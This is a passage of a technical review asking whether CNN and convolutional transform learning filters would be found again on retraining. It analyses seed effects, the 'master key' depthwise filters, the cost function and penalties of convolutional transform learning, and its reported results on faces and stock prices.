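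On this evidence, the starting values mattered more than the particular examples. But the comparison rests on pictures of the filters, with no correlations or other measurements. It also favours runs that share a seed, because they start with the same filters in the same order. A run with a new seed could learn the same filters in a different order, and the two sets would look quite different side by side until someone matched the filters.

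The amount of training data also matters. One of the three regions of Mars supplied 1,223 images and another 2,506, and half of each set was used for training. With so little data, the filters may have stayed close to their random starting values. *Convergent Learning* used ImageNet, which is several hundred times larger, and found many first-layer filters that two networks had both learned from unrelated starting values.

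Cohen and colleagues suggest that the seed matters because training leaves some filters unused. For example, if pixel values are never negative and a first-layer filter has no bias and only negative weights, its output is zero or less on every window. The ReLU turns these outputs into zero, so the gradient is also zero and the filter keeps its starting values (unless weight decay shrinks them). Other filters lose their influence because the next layer gives them tiny weights. Their method, *RandomOut*, gives a filter new random values whenever its gradient almost vanishes. It raised the median accuracy of the Inception network by 3.3 points, and in CraterCNN it helped about as much as adding one or two filters to each layer. Both gains suggest that some filters had been contributing little.

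The 26% failure rate is for a network without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each channel during training. Adding it prevented nearly all the failures, which were the most dramatic effect of the seed, but the successful runs may still learn different filters.

### Eight shapes in depthwise layers

The best recent evidence for convergence comes from depthwise-separable CNNs. In an ordinary CNN, a 3 × 3 filter that spans 64 channels has 576 weights. A depthwise filter covers only one channel, so a 7 × 7 filter has 49 weights in any layer, and researchers can compare them directly. A separate pointwise layer then forms weighted sums of the channels at each position.

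Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, reported that depthwise filters form recognisable patterns in all layers. Their method sorted more than 90% of the filters in ConvNeXt, a modern CNN for images, into clusters that resemble Gaussian blurs, differences between two blurs, and the derivatives of these. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2024), much the same team proposed that depthwise filters tend towards the same general sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

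Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues reduced the sets to eight filters in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025). They first shifted every filter so that its numbers averaged zero and scaled it to length 1. They then trained a small network to compress each filter into a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuild the filter from that number. Rebuilding from 50 evenly spaced values gave 50 candidate shapes. For each trained filter, they found the candidate x and numbers a and b that brought ax + b closest to it, and replaced the filter with ax + b. They then repeatedly removed the candidate that the model's accuracy depended on least, and refined the search around the best ten.

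All the filters in a model could then be replaced without any retraining. The accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Model | Trained filters | Original | 50 candidates | 10 evenly spaced | 8 selected | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 1.0% |

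The search used only ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, but the same eight shapes also worked in HorNet, which has a substantially different design. Four compare neighbouring pixels, two respond to broader horizontal or vertical changes, one responds to a spot that differs from its surroundings, and one is a slight blur. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates them to the idealised filters of scale-space theory, a mathematical account of images at different levels of blur.

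The strength of this evidence depends on what the matching ignores. Ignoring the factor a matters little, since the pointwise layer can absorb it, even if it is negative. Ignoring the shift b matters more, because a shift makes a filter respond to level as well as to rises. For example, the matching treats (0, 1, 2) and (−1, 0, 1) as one shape because they differ only by a constant, but on the flat window (2, 2, 2) the first gives 6 and the second gives 0. Eight shapes with adjustable shifts therefore represent more than eight features.

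Accuracy after replacement also depends on how well a network tolerates errors in its filters. With the ten evenly spaced shapes, HorNet Tiny's accuracy was 66.3%, while ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's fell to 1.0%. Even with the eight selected shapes, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny lost 6.3 percentage points of accuracy, so its original filters contained some detail that its accuracy depended on.

Babaiee and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny from scratch with the eight shapes frozen. It reached 82.7% accuracy, against 82.5% for ordinary training. The eight shapes are therefore sufficient, because the pointwise layers can learn to work with them. But this doesn't show that ordinary training would have found them. The transfer experiments in the hypothesis paper have the same limitation. The team trained one network on the man-made objects in ImageNet, froze its depthwise filters, and trained the rest of the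 network on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without the transfer. But shuffling the filters across layers lowered it only to 86.2%, so a network can evidently do well with filters it would not have learned in those layers.

These experiments also do not retrain one model with several seeds and match its channels. Two runs could use the same eight shapes but assign them to different channels, and the pointwise layers could combine them into different features. When the team froze pointwise layers instead, accuracy fell even if the layers came from a network trained on the same data. On a dataset of food photographs, it dropped from 87.6% to 63.6%. Since retraining failed even with the network's own pointwise weights, its failure with another network's weights is little evidence of whether the two had learned the same features.

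### Units shared by different models

Other work looks for units shared across whole models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including three ResNet-50 CNNs trained in different ways, several transformers and several image generators. It resized the units' output maps to match, correlated them over 1,600 generated images, and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. After merging near-duplicates, it typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, skin tone and the colour red. This is a small number compared with the 2,048 output channels in the final stage of a ResNet-50 alone. But a concept had to appear in every model in the set, and the models differed in design and training as well as seed, so two runs of one CNN might share far more.

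Mutual matching pairs two units only if each is the other's single best match, so duplicate filters can't share a partner. The example with rise and level filters therefore yields only two pairs, because the best match for A's second rise filter is already paired with the first. But the method sets no minimum correlation, so the two most similar units in any pair of networks always count as a match, even if their correlation is low. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, therefore also ran it on untrained networks. They found few matches there and no consistent growth with model size.

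Dravid and colleagues found that in trained transformers, the number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units would have three to five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall by half or more. They did not test CNNs, but their result shows how the number of units that converge can rise while their share of the total falls.

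Units that are more interpretable tend to have closer matches in other networks. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) compared two CNNs, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers. They gave each unit an automated score for how selective and interpretable its responses are, and found its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in another network. The two measures rose together in all twelve comparisons, which covered every pair of networks in both directions. An analyst who looks only at the most interpretable units may therefore overestimate how much of a network would reappear in another.

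### Why the middle layers might match poorly

A low match between units has at least two possible causes. The second network may lack the feature, or it may have the feature but spread it over several units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) demonstrates the second cause in toy models that squeeze 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Such models have to store features as overlapping combinations of units, an arrangement known as superposition. Pairs of models that differed only in their starting values had many features in common, but almost no unit had a match above 0.5. For the models with 16 and 32 units, agreement rose significantly after a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate the mixed features, had processed the outputs. (Sparse autoencoders depend on the seed themselves. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic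 Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in a set of 512 had a match in a second run, but only 54.5% in a set of 32,768.)

Superposition could explain why 92% of the conv4 filters in *Convergent Learning* had no good match, but it can't be the whole explanation if the features combine linearly. The mapping between the networks should then have recovered them, but in conv4 it barely did. Either the mapping was poorly trained, the ReLU had removed information it needed, or the two networks had learned partly different features. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

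There is also evidence that individual units in the deeper layers of ordinary CNNs are not wholly arbitrary. Khosla and Williams found that these units match across networks better than chance. They would not if only the space they span mattered and training chose the units within it at random. Even so, most units could still have no close counterpart in another network.

Architecture also matters. When Babaiee and colleagues repeated the transfer from man-made to natural objects with ordinary CNNs, a ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 transferred layers frozen. Smaller ResNets kept much less, close to the result for AlexNet, the older network in which the effect was first studied and from which the figures for conv1 to conv5 come. Filters in large modern CNNs may therefore be more general than those in AlexNet. But a network may be able to use another network's filter without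 being likely to learn that filter itself.

Training can also change how much models have in common. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares dimensions of object representation across 162 models. One dimension might, for example, separate animals from tools. Some dimensions recur across architectures, training objectives and datasets, while others are specific to a model. Further training to match human judgements of similarity made the dimensions more universal in eight of the nine models tested. These dimensions describe a model's representation as a whole and need not correspond to single filters, so two networks could share them and still have different filters.

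## How does convolutional transform learning find its filters?

Convolutional transform learning learns filters whose outputs are close to a set of codes, which are numbers that must be non-negative and should mostly be zero. It learns the codes along with the filters, so it needs no labels. Two penalties stop the filters from shrinking to zero or all becoming alike, which would otherwise be the easiest way to fit the codes. The resulting layer computes the same thing as a CNN layer with a ReLU. Researchers have used its features to recognise faces and forecast stock prices. They measured how well the features worked in those tasks but did not test whether training again would find the same filters.

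### The cost, term by term

Put each window of the data in a row of a matrix S and each filter in a column of the filter matrix T. The product ST then holds the output of every filter on every window. A matrix X of the same shape holds the codes. In the first CTL paper, Maggu and colleagues minimise

½‖ST − X‖² + β‖X‖₁ + μ‖T‖² − λ log det T, with every entry of X at least 0.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, ‖X‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the codes, and β, μ and λ are positive weights that the user chooses. If T is not square, log det T stands for the sum of the logarithms of its singular values.

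The first term measures the fit between outputs and codes. On its own, it does not influence the filters, since any filters fit perfectly if X = ST. Requiring non-negative codes penalises negative outputs. For example, the rise filter (−1, 0, 1) gave −4 at the end of the signal 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 1. The nearest allowed code is 0, so that window adds ½ × 16 = 8 to the term. But a filter with only positive numbers still fits positive data perfectly.

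The sparsity term, β‖X‖₁, also penalises positive outputs, though less than negative ones are penalised. If β = 0.5, the best code for an output of 3 is 2.5, which adds 0.125 + 1.25 = 1.375 to the loss. An output of −3 adds 4.5. The part of the loss that depends on the data is therefore lower for filters that give outputs near zero on most windows and large positive outputs on a few. Without the sparsity term, the learned filters might not depend on the data at all. On non-negative data such as pixel values, the filters (c, 0) and (0, c) each copy one value, up to scale, so they fit perfectly. At the right scale c they also minimise the two penalties on T, so they are optimal for any images.

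The fit and sparsity terms are both zero if all filters and codes are zero. The log-determinant penalty excludes this solution because it grows without limit as any singular value of T approaches zero. For the same reason, it excludes two identical filters in a square T. For example, filters (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) give a determinant of 0.01 and a penalty of 4.6λ. The penalty keeps growing as the second filter approaches the first.

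Maggu and colleagues add the norm penalty μ‖T‖² to keep the filters from growing indefinitely. Multiplying T by 10 lowers the log-determinant penalty by 2.3λ for each singular value, so if no other term increases, the total falls without limit as T grows. When β is positive, larger filters usually also raise the fit and sparsity terms, which grow faster than a logarithm, so the norm penalty is essential mainly in versions with no sparsity term.

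### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the best filters for the current codes, then the best codes for the new filters. Each step adds a small cost for moving away from the previous values, which keeps the changes moderate. With a step size of γ, the filter step is:

1. Compute A = SᵀS + (1/γ + 2μ)I and B = SᵀX + T/γ, where T holds the old filters and I is the identity matrix.
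2. Decompose A^(−1/2)B into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values σ.
3. Replace each σ by d = ½(σ + √(σ² + 4λ)).
4. Multiply the result by A^(−1/2) to get the new filters.

The third line comes from setting the slope of the cost to zero, which gives d − λ/d = σ for each singular value separately. (Maggu and colleagues print 2λ where this derivation gives 4λ, which is equivalent to halving λ.) The singular values stay the same if λ = 0, but a positive λ increases them all, the smallest by the greatest proportion. Even σ = 0 becomes √λ, so a square T never loses rank.

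The code step is simpler. With γ = 1, it averages each old code with the new output, subtracts β/2, and sets negative values to zero.

A small example uses the signal 0, 1, 0 and two filters of length two. The windows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so SᵀS is the identity. The filters start nearly alike, at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), with codes equal to their outputs, and μ = 1, λ = 0.24, β = 0.1 and γ = 1. Then A = 4I and B is twice the old T, so A^(−1/2)B equals the old T. Its singular values are 1, for what the filters share, and 0.2, for how they differ. The formula turns 1 into 1.2 and 0.2 into 0.6. The final multiplication halves both, so the new filters are (0.45, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.45).

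The condition number has fallen from 5 to 2, so the filters are now less alike. With λ = 0 they would have become (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3), which are the old filters at half the size, and further rounds would have shrunk them toward zero.

The first filter's outputs are now 0.15 and 0.45, and its old codes were 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging each output with its old code, then subtracting 0.05, gives new codes of 0.225 and 0.475. The smaller code reaches zero in the fourth round. The filters eventually settle at about (0.32, 0) and (0, 0.32), each with one nonzero code. Maggu and colleagues found that about ten rounds were usually enough for photographs of faces.

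### From codes to a ReLU layer

Once the filters are fixed, each code depends only on the corresponding filter output. If the only requirement is that codes be non-negative, the best code for an output u is ReLU(u), which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. With the sparsity term it becomes ReLU(u − β), so β acts as a negative bias that all filters share. Other penalties on the codes lead to other activation functions. An ordinary CNN layer can therefore compute anything a trained CTL layer can, but their filters are trained differently.

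There are two ways to stack such layers. One, used by Maggu and colleagues in *Deep Convolutional Transform Learning*, gives every layer its own codes, fit term and penalties, and uses each layer's codes as input to the next. The filters keep their closed-form update. The codes of a middle layer have no closed-form update, because they must match their own layer's filter outputs and also work as input to the next layer, so the algorithm finds them iteratively. In their formulation, each filter after the first layer covers only one channel, so the channels never mix, unlike in an ordinary CNN.

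In *DeConFuse*, Gupta and colleagues instead replace the codes in every layer except the last with the activation function applied to the filters' outputs, so the earlier layers become a standard network. They can then train everything together by gradient descent, setting negative codes to zero after each step. This also lets them use activations other than ReLU, and they chose SELU, which compresses negative values instead of removing them. They no longer have a closed-form filter update, and they still need the singular values of each filter matrix at every step to compute the log-determinant penalty. These matrices are small, so this adds little computation.

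DeConFuse has five inputs for each stock: the opening, closing, highest and lowest prices and the net asset value. Each input has its own branch, with four filters of length five in the first layer and eight of length three in the second. A fully connected layer combines the branches into one set of non-negative features, and its weights have the same two penalties as the filters. *ConFuse*, the earlier version, has one convolutional layer per branch. Gupta and colleagues trained its branches and combining layer jointly because, they warned, training the branches first could make the solution too sensitive to its starting values.

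The log-determinant penalty does not guarantee distinct filters in the second layer of DeConFuse, let alone unique ones. The paper defines the filter matrix as filter length by number of filters, so in this layer it is 3 × 8 and has only three singular values. All three can be positive even if two of the eight filters are identical.

*SuperDeConFuse* adds labels and trains the branches together with a classifier for trading decisions. Gupta and colleagues remove the activation functions after the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers, and instead require those layers' outputs to be non-negative. This is meant to keep units from getting stuck at zero.

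### Recognising faces

Maggu and colleagues tested the single-layer method on three sets of face photographs. YALE has 165 images of 15 people, Extended YALE B has 2,432 images of 38 people, and the part of AR-Faces that they used has 2,600 images of 100 people. They learned five filters of 5 × 5 pixels without labels and gave the outputs to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that does use labels. They compared this with an SVM on the raw images, on features from ordinary transform learning, and on features from dictionary learning, which finds patterns whose weighted sums rebuild the data. They also trained a small CNN with labels from start to finish. It had two convolutional layers, with 64 and 128 filters. The percentages of test images identified correctly were:

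| Dataset | Raw images | Transform learning | Dictionary learning | CTL | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YALE | 68.00 | 78.00 | 80.00 | 88.00 | 84.00 |
| Extended YALE B | 93.24 | 94.21 | 95.58 | 97.38 | 98.60 |
| AR-Faces | 87.33 | 84.33 | 97.67 | 88.87 | 95.50 |

CTL beat ordinary transform learning on all three datasets, so sliding small filters along the image seems to help. Its lead over the CNN on YALE, 88% to 84%, is weak evidence because it amounts to about two photographs in a test set of about 50. On AR-Faces, which had 600 test images, the CNN beat CTL by 6.63 percentage points, and dictionary learning beat both.

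The researchers suggested that the CNN did poorly because it had too little training data, but their other results don't fit this well. When they divided YALE so that each person had between two and eight training images, CTL with an SVM beat the CNN with six, seven or eight images per person, tied with three, and lost with two, four or five. If a shortage of data had been the problem, the CNN should have done worst relative to CTL with the fewest images.

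Accuracy also depended heavily on the classifier. On AR-Faces, CTL reached 88.87% with an SVM but 56.00% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. These scores therefore measure how well the features suit a particular classifier, and quite different filters could score equally well.

Maggu and colleagues include pictures of the filters learned on YALE at four sizes, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They describe the filters as nontrivial and nonidentical, which supports the claim that the filters are distinct. They show one set for each size, so readers cannot tell from the pictures whether another run would find the same filters.

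In the later paper, the team added layers and again used an SVM:

| Layers | YALE, 150 × 150 pixels | YALE, 32 × 32 pixels | Extended YALE B | AR-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.00 | 88.00 | 97.38 | 88.87 |
| 2 | 94.28 | 89.11 | 97.00 | 92.22 |
| 3 | 96.00 | 90.00 | 98.00 | 97.67 |
| 4 | 92.21 | 87.73 | 94.44 | 82.21 |

Three layers were best on every dataset, and four were worse than one. Maggu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on small training sets. On AR-Faces, three layers reached 97.67%, more than the CNN's 95.50% in the first paper, but the researchers did not run a CNN this time, saying that it needs labels. The deeper features helped less with clustering, which groups images without labels. A standard clustering method scored 0.785 on raw Extended YALE B images and 0.788 on the three-layer features, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true groups and 0 is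 chance. It ran about 16 times faster on the three-layer features.

The two papers differ on one figure, CTL's accuracy on YALE at 32 × 32 pixels with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is 70.00% in the first and 58.85% in the second. Different image splits, classifier settings or filters could explain the difference.

### Forecasting stock prices

The 150 stocks in the DeConFuse experiments trade on India's National Stock Exchange, and the data run from 2014 to 2018. Gupta and colleagues gave the features for each stock to a simple regression that forecast the next day's values. The two competitors were TimeNet, a recurrent network, and ConvTimeNet, a CNN, both trained with labels. The mean absolute errors, averaged over all stocks, were:

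| Method | Open | Close | High | Low | Net asset value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeConFuse | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.410 |
| TimeNet | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.511 |
| ConvTimeNet | 1.550 | 1.550 | 1.530 | 1.560 | 2.350 |

CTL's almost hundredfold advantage over a CNN on closing prices may be mostly due to the CNN's poor performance. Tomorrow's opening price is usually close to today's closing price, which is one of the inputs, so a forecast that repeated today's price would have been a useful comparison, but the paper does not include one.

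The low errors in *ConFuse* can't be due to the penalties alone, because they also depend on the activation function. Gupta and colleagues tried six activation functions with the same penalties and penalty weights. The error on closing prices ranged from 0.017 with leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, to 0.259 with tanh. With tanh, the model was only slightly better than TimeNet.

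Deciding whether to buy or sell was much harder. DeConFuse had an F1 score of 0.628, against 0.490 for TimeNet and 0.413 for ConvTimeNet. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found. DeConFuse's score came mostly from its recall of 0.810, while its precision was only 0.520. If half of all days were buying days, a rule that always predicted "buy" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667.

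The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative here. It is the probability that the model ranks a random buying day above a random selling day, so guessing gives 0.5. DeConFuse reached 0.543, TimeNet 0.513 and ConvTimeNet 0.524. The single-layer ConFuse with SELU also reached 0.543, with an F1 score of 0.619, so the second layer of filters added almost nothing to trading performance.

Gupta and colleagues kept the same experimental design in the journal version, so it adds no evidence about the filters themselves.

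### Have later papers tested the penalty?

Most later work has extended CTL or made it faster. *Accelerated Log-Regularized Convolutional Transform Learning and Its Convergence Guarantee* (2021) uses a logarithmic regulariser to obtain sparser codes, and introduces a new algorithm to solve the resulting problem, which it describes as nonconvex. It reports a better fit, sparser codes and faster convergence than existing CTL algorithms.

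Other papers use CTL for clustering. Neural networks for clustering often include a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the input from the features, because otherwise the features could all collapse to zero. In CTL, the log-determinant penalty already keeps the filters from collapsing to zero, so *Deep Convolutional K-Means Clustering* omits the decoder. This reduces the number of weights to learn and the risk of overfitting. These benefits don't depend on the filters being unique.

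*Deep Clustering* (Goel, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the Delhi group, collects several of these methods. On aerial images with many colour bands, accuracy again rose with depth up to three layers and fell at four. Goel says the penalties promote "diversity and non-degeneracy", which is weaker wording than in DeConFuse. But when presenting DeConFCluster, a clustering version of DeConFuse, Goel also writes that learning unique transforms leads to diverse and interpretable representations. The evidence is clustering scores, and Goel does not test whether people can interpret the filters or features.

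The thesis varies the weights of the two penalties but never sets either to zero. For DeConFCluster, Goel tried five combinations, with λ between 0.01 and 0.0001 and μ between 0.001 and 0.00001. On three of the four datasets, every score was the same to two decimals across all five combinations. On the fourth, a set of handwritten digits called Mfeat, accuracy fell from 95.00% to 91.80% at the lowest weights. Goel concludes that the method is robust to the choice of weights and that the penalties play an essential role.

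The training settings may also explain the identical scores. One of the three datasets, 100leaves, has 1,600 images, 16 for each of 100 kinds of leaf. Goel processed them all in one batch for 25 passes, so training took only 25 gradient steps, with a learning rate of 0.000005. At λ = 0.01, the log-determinant penalty would change a singular value near 1 by about a millionth over the whole run. Unless some singular values started very close to zero, the filters would have been almost the same without the penalty. On Mfeat, where training took many more steps, the log-determinant penalty did affect the scores, although clustering scores don't show how the filters changed. Lowering λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 with μ unchanged cut accuracy from 94.70% to 91.80%, while changing μ alone left every score the same.

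The original CTL, deep CTL, ConFuse and DeConFuse papers do not report comparing filters from several random starts or running the method with λ = 0, and Goel reports neither test for the clustering experiments. In the original CTL paper, Maggu and colleagues write that changing λ has an important effect on the learned filters, but they give no measurements. Such tests would have taken little time, since learning the filters for one of their small face datasets took about a minute.

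## What do the norm and log-determinant penalties fix, and what do they leave free?

When a layer has no more filters than there are values in each filter, the norm and log-determinant penalties are lowest when the filters all have one particular length and are at right angles to each other. Rotating the whole set leaves the penalties unchanged, so infinitely many sets of filters attain the minimum. If a layer has more filters than values per filter, the penalties don't even exclude exact duplicates. Gupta and colleagues credited the uniqueness of their filters to these two terms alone, so it makes sense to examine them separately before considering the data and the sparsity of the codes.

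### The lowest penalty

The sum of the squared entries of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. If the filter matrix T has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the two penalties together are

μ‖T‖² − λ log det T = Σ(μσᵢ² − λ log σᵢ).

Each singular value appears in its own term, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. The slope of μσ² − λ log σ is 2μσ − λ/σ, which is zero when σ² = λ/(2μ). Since the slope always increases with σ, this is the only minimum, so the penalty is lowest exactly when every singular value equals √(λ/(2μ)). *Adaptive Sparse Representations and Their Applications* (Ravishankar, 2014), a doctoral thesis on the transform learning that CTL builds on, proves the same result.

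A square matrix whose singular values are all equal is a scaled orthogonal matrix. Its columns, which are the filters here, are at right angles to each other and all have length √(λ/2μ). Conversely, any set of mutually perpendicular filters of that length attains the minimum, whichever way the filters point.

Maggu and colleagues nearly state this in the first CTL paper, where they write that T⁻¹ = (2μ/λ)T as μ tends to infinity. The T on the right-hand side should be transposed. The corrected equation holds for all orthogonal matrices of the right scale, and only those.

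### Different filters, same penalty

Let λ = 2 and μ = 1, so that the best value for each singular value is 1. For two filters of two values each, some possible pairs are:

| Filters | Norm penalty | Log-determinant penalty | Total | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 2 |
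| (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) | 2.00 | 9.21 | 11.21 | 200 |

The last three pairs have higher totals because their filters are not at right angles, differ in length, or are nearly identical. The top two pairs both attain the minimum. One of them, (1, 0) and (0, 1), copies single samples, so the window 2, 5 gives 2 and 5. The other measures the average and the difference, up to scale, and gives 4.95 and −2.12 for the same window. These two pairs are shorter versions of Q and P from earlier, and an analyst would describe them just as differently.

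Every rotation of these pairs also has a penalty of 2. Turning (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 30 degrees gives roughly (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.50, 0.87), which have no simple description. The penalty doesn't fix the signs either. Replacing (1, −1)/√2 with (−1, 1)/√2 leaves it at 2, but if a ReLU follows, the change turns a detector of falls into a detector of rises.

If training minimised only the penalties, the starting values would determine which of these pairs it reached. Any matrix T can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values. The gradient of the penalties is then U(2μΣ − λΣ⁻¹)Vᵀ, so small gradient steps change Σ but leave U and V unchanged. A run that starts at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while one that starts at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.4) ends at the average-and-difference pair. Maggu and colleagues wrote that the starting value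 of T plays no role in learning. If that is so, something other than the penalties must determine which pair training reaches.

The penalties also don't depend on where a value sits within a filter. Suppose a layer has several 5 × 5 edge-detecting filters, and we shuffle the 25 pixel positions in the same random way in every filter. The filters' lengths and the angles between them stay the same, and so do the penalties, but the edge patterns become scattered dots.

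### Counting the remaining freedom

Two filters of two values each have four numbers in total. Fixing their lengths and the right angle between them imposes three conditions, which leaves one number free, the angle of rotation. With k filters of n values, there are kn numbers in total. If k is at most n, the minimum imposes k conditions on the lengths and k(k − 1)/2 on the angles.

A square T for 5 × 5 images has 25 filters of 25 values each, or 625 numbers. Fixing the filters' lengths imposes 25 conditions and fixing the angles between them imposes 300, so 300 dimensions remain free. Maggu and colleagues used only five such filters in their face recognition experiments, or 125 numbers. Fixing the five lengths and ten angles leaves 110 dimensions free.

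With fewer filters, the penalties therefore leave a larger share of the numbers undetermined, 88% with five filters compared with 48% with 25. Five random noise patterns, made orthogonal and scaled to the right length, would have the lowest possible penalty.

This freedom is far larger than the term "essentially unique" allows. The term permits changes in the filters' order and signs, which give only finitely many variants of 25 filters, while the minimisers form a continuous set of 300 dimensions. Scale, which can vary separately for every channel in an ordinary ReLU network, is the only continuous ambiguity the penalties remove. But the length they favour depends on the ratio of λ to μ, which the user chooses.

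### What the penalties were designed to do

Ravishankar and the thesis supervisor, Yoram Bresler, introduced transform learning and these penalties for tasks such as removing noise from images. They chose the penalties to prevent three kinds of degenerate solution, and none of their reasons required the solution to be unique.

Suppose the two values in every window are equal, as in a flat signal. The filter (1, −1) then outputs zero everywhere, the sparsest possible output. Without any penalty, training could use this filter for every channel. Ravishankar notes that limiting the filters' size would not prevent this repetition. The log-determinant penalty prevents both the repetition and the all-zero solution.

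On its own, though, the log-determinant penalty falls as the filters grow, and (1, −1) can grow freely because it outputs zero at any scale. Ravishankar shows how unequal the filters can become by constructing a matrix with one huge filter and very small ones. For example, multiplying the difference filter in the average-and-difference pair by 100 and the average filter by 0.1 makes the determinant ten times larger in magnitude, so the log-determinant penalty falls while the outputs stay close to zero. But the condition number is then 1,000, and the filter that carries all the information has almost vanished. The norm penalty rules this out, since the difference filter alone adds 10,000μ.

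Together the two penalties limit the condition number. If E is the amount by which the total exceeds its minimum, Ravishankar proves that the condition number is at most

e^(E/λ) + √(e^(2E/λ) − 1).

With λ = 2, the penalty for the filters (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) exceeds its minimum by 0.446. The bound on their condition number is then 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, which is exactly the true value. For the filters (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), the bound is about 6 and the true condition number is 4.

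In *ℓ0 Sparsifying Transform Learning with Efficient Optimal Updates and Convergence Guarantees* (2014), Ravishankar and Bresler also report that learned transforms have condition numbers very close to 1 in practice, even when λ is finite. This supports only half of the later description of CTL filters as "unique and near to orthogonal", because the penalties make filters nearly orthogonal but orthogonality doesn't make them unique.

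In the thesis, Ravishankar notes that reordering the filters or changing their signs can produce equivalent solutions, says that this "is of no concern", and leaves the ambiguity in place. Ravishankar adds that the solution the algorithm finds will depend on the starting point. Accepting this ambiguity is reasonable when the aim is to clean up a photograph, because equivalent filters do the job equally well, but it is harder to accept when the aim is to interpret the filters.

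Requiring T to be positive definite, which for a symmetric matrix means that all its eigenvalues are positive, would remove this freedom. The penalties would then have a single minimiser, the identity matrix times √(λ/2μ), whose filters each copy one value. Ravishankar considers this requirement in the thesis but rejects it as too restrictive, since it would exclude many well-known transforms, including the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a signal by its average and its waves of increasing frequency.

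### More filters than values

A matrix has only as many singular values as its smaller dimension. If a layer has four filters of two values, T is 2 × 4 and has two singular values. With λ = 2 and μ = 1, the lowest penalty is still 2, and all of these sets attain it:

- (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each divided by √2.
- (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each divided by √2.
- (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0).

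The second set, [I I]/√2, where I is the identity matrix, contains every filter twice. In the third set, half the filters do nothing. The penalties cannot distinguish these sets from the first because, in a wide matrix, they only require the rows to have equal length and be at right angles. The rows of [I I]/√2 are (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2, which meet both conditions. So in this case the penalties do not guarantee that the filters differ from one another, which is the weakest sense of "unique".

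In a square matrix, the log-determinant term pushes similar filters apart, which fits Gupta and colleagues' statement that it "breaks symmetry and forces diversity" in the learned transforms. In a wide matrix of full rank, though, two identical filters stay identical unless another term separates them, because the gradient with respect to a filter t is −λ(TTᵀ)⁻¹t, which is the same for both.

Maggu and colleagues do not count surplus filters as distinct, but they claim that when there are fewer filters than values, any positive μ makes the filters distinct. However, μ is the weight of the norm penalty, which does not prevent duplicates, whereas a positive λ does.

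The problem may affect the second layer of DeConFuse, where the paper defines the filter matrix as 3 × 8. With λ/(2μ) = 1, one minimiser of the two penalties contains (1, 0, 0)/√2, (0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1)/√2 twice each, plus two filters of zeros.

However, the paper describes this layer inconsistently. The first layer has four filters, so it should output four channels, but the list of architectures gives the second layer five input channels. A standard convolutional filter would span all the input channels and have 12 or 15 values instead of three. The penalty excludes duplicates if the code puts each whole filter in one column, which makes the matrix 12 × 8 or 15 × 8, but allows them if the code follows the stated dimensions. In the first layer, the penalty excludes duplicates in either case, because the four filters each have five values on a single channel.

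Ravishankar recognised that wide layers need further constraints, so a later chapter of the thesis fixes every filter's length at 1 and penalises similarity by adding the sum of |⟨tⱼ, tₖ⟩|ᵖ over all pairs of different filters. With lengths fixed at 1, the inner product ⟨tⱼ, tₖ⟩ is 1 if the two filters are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

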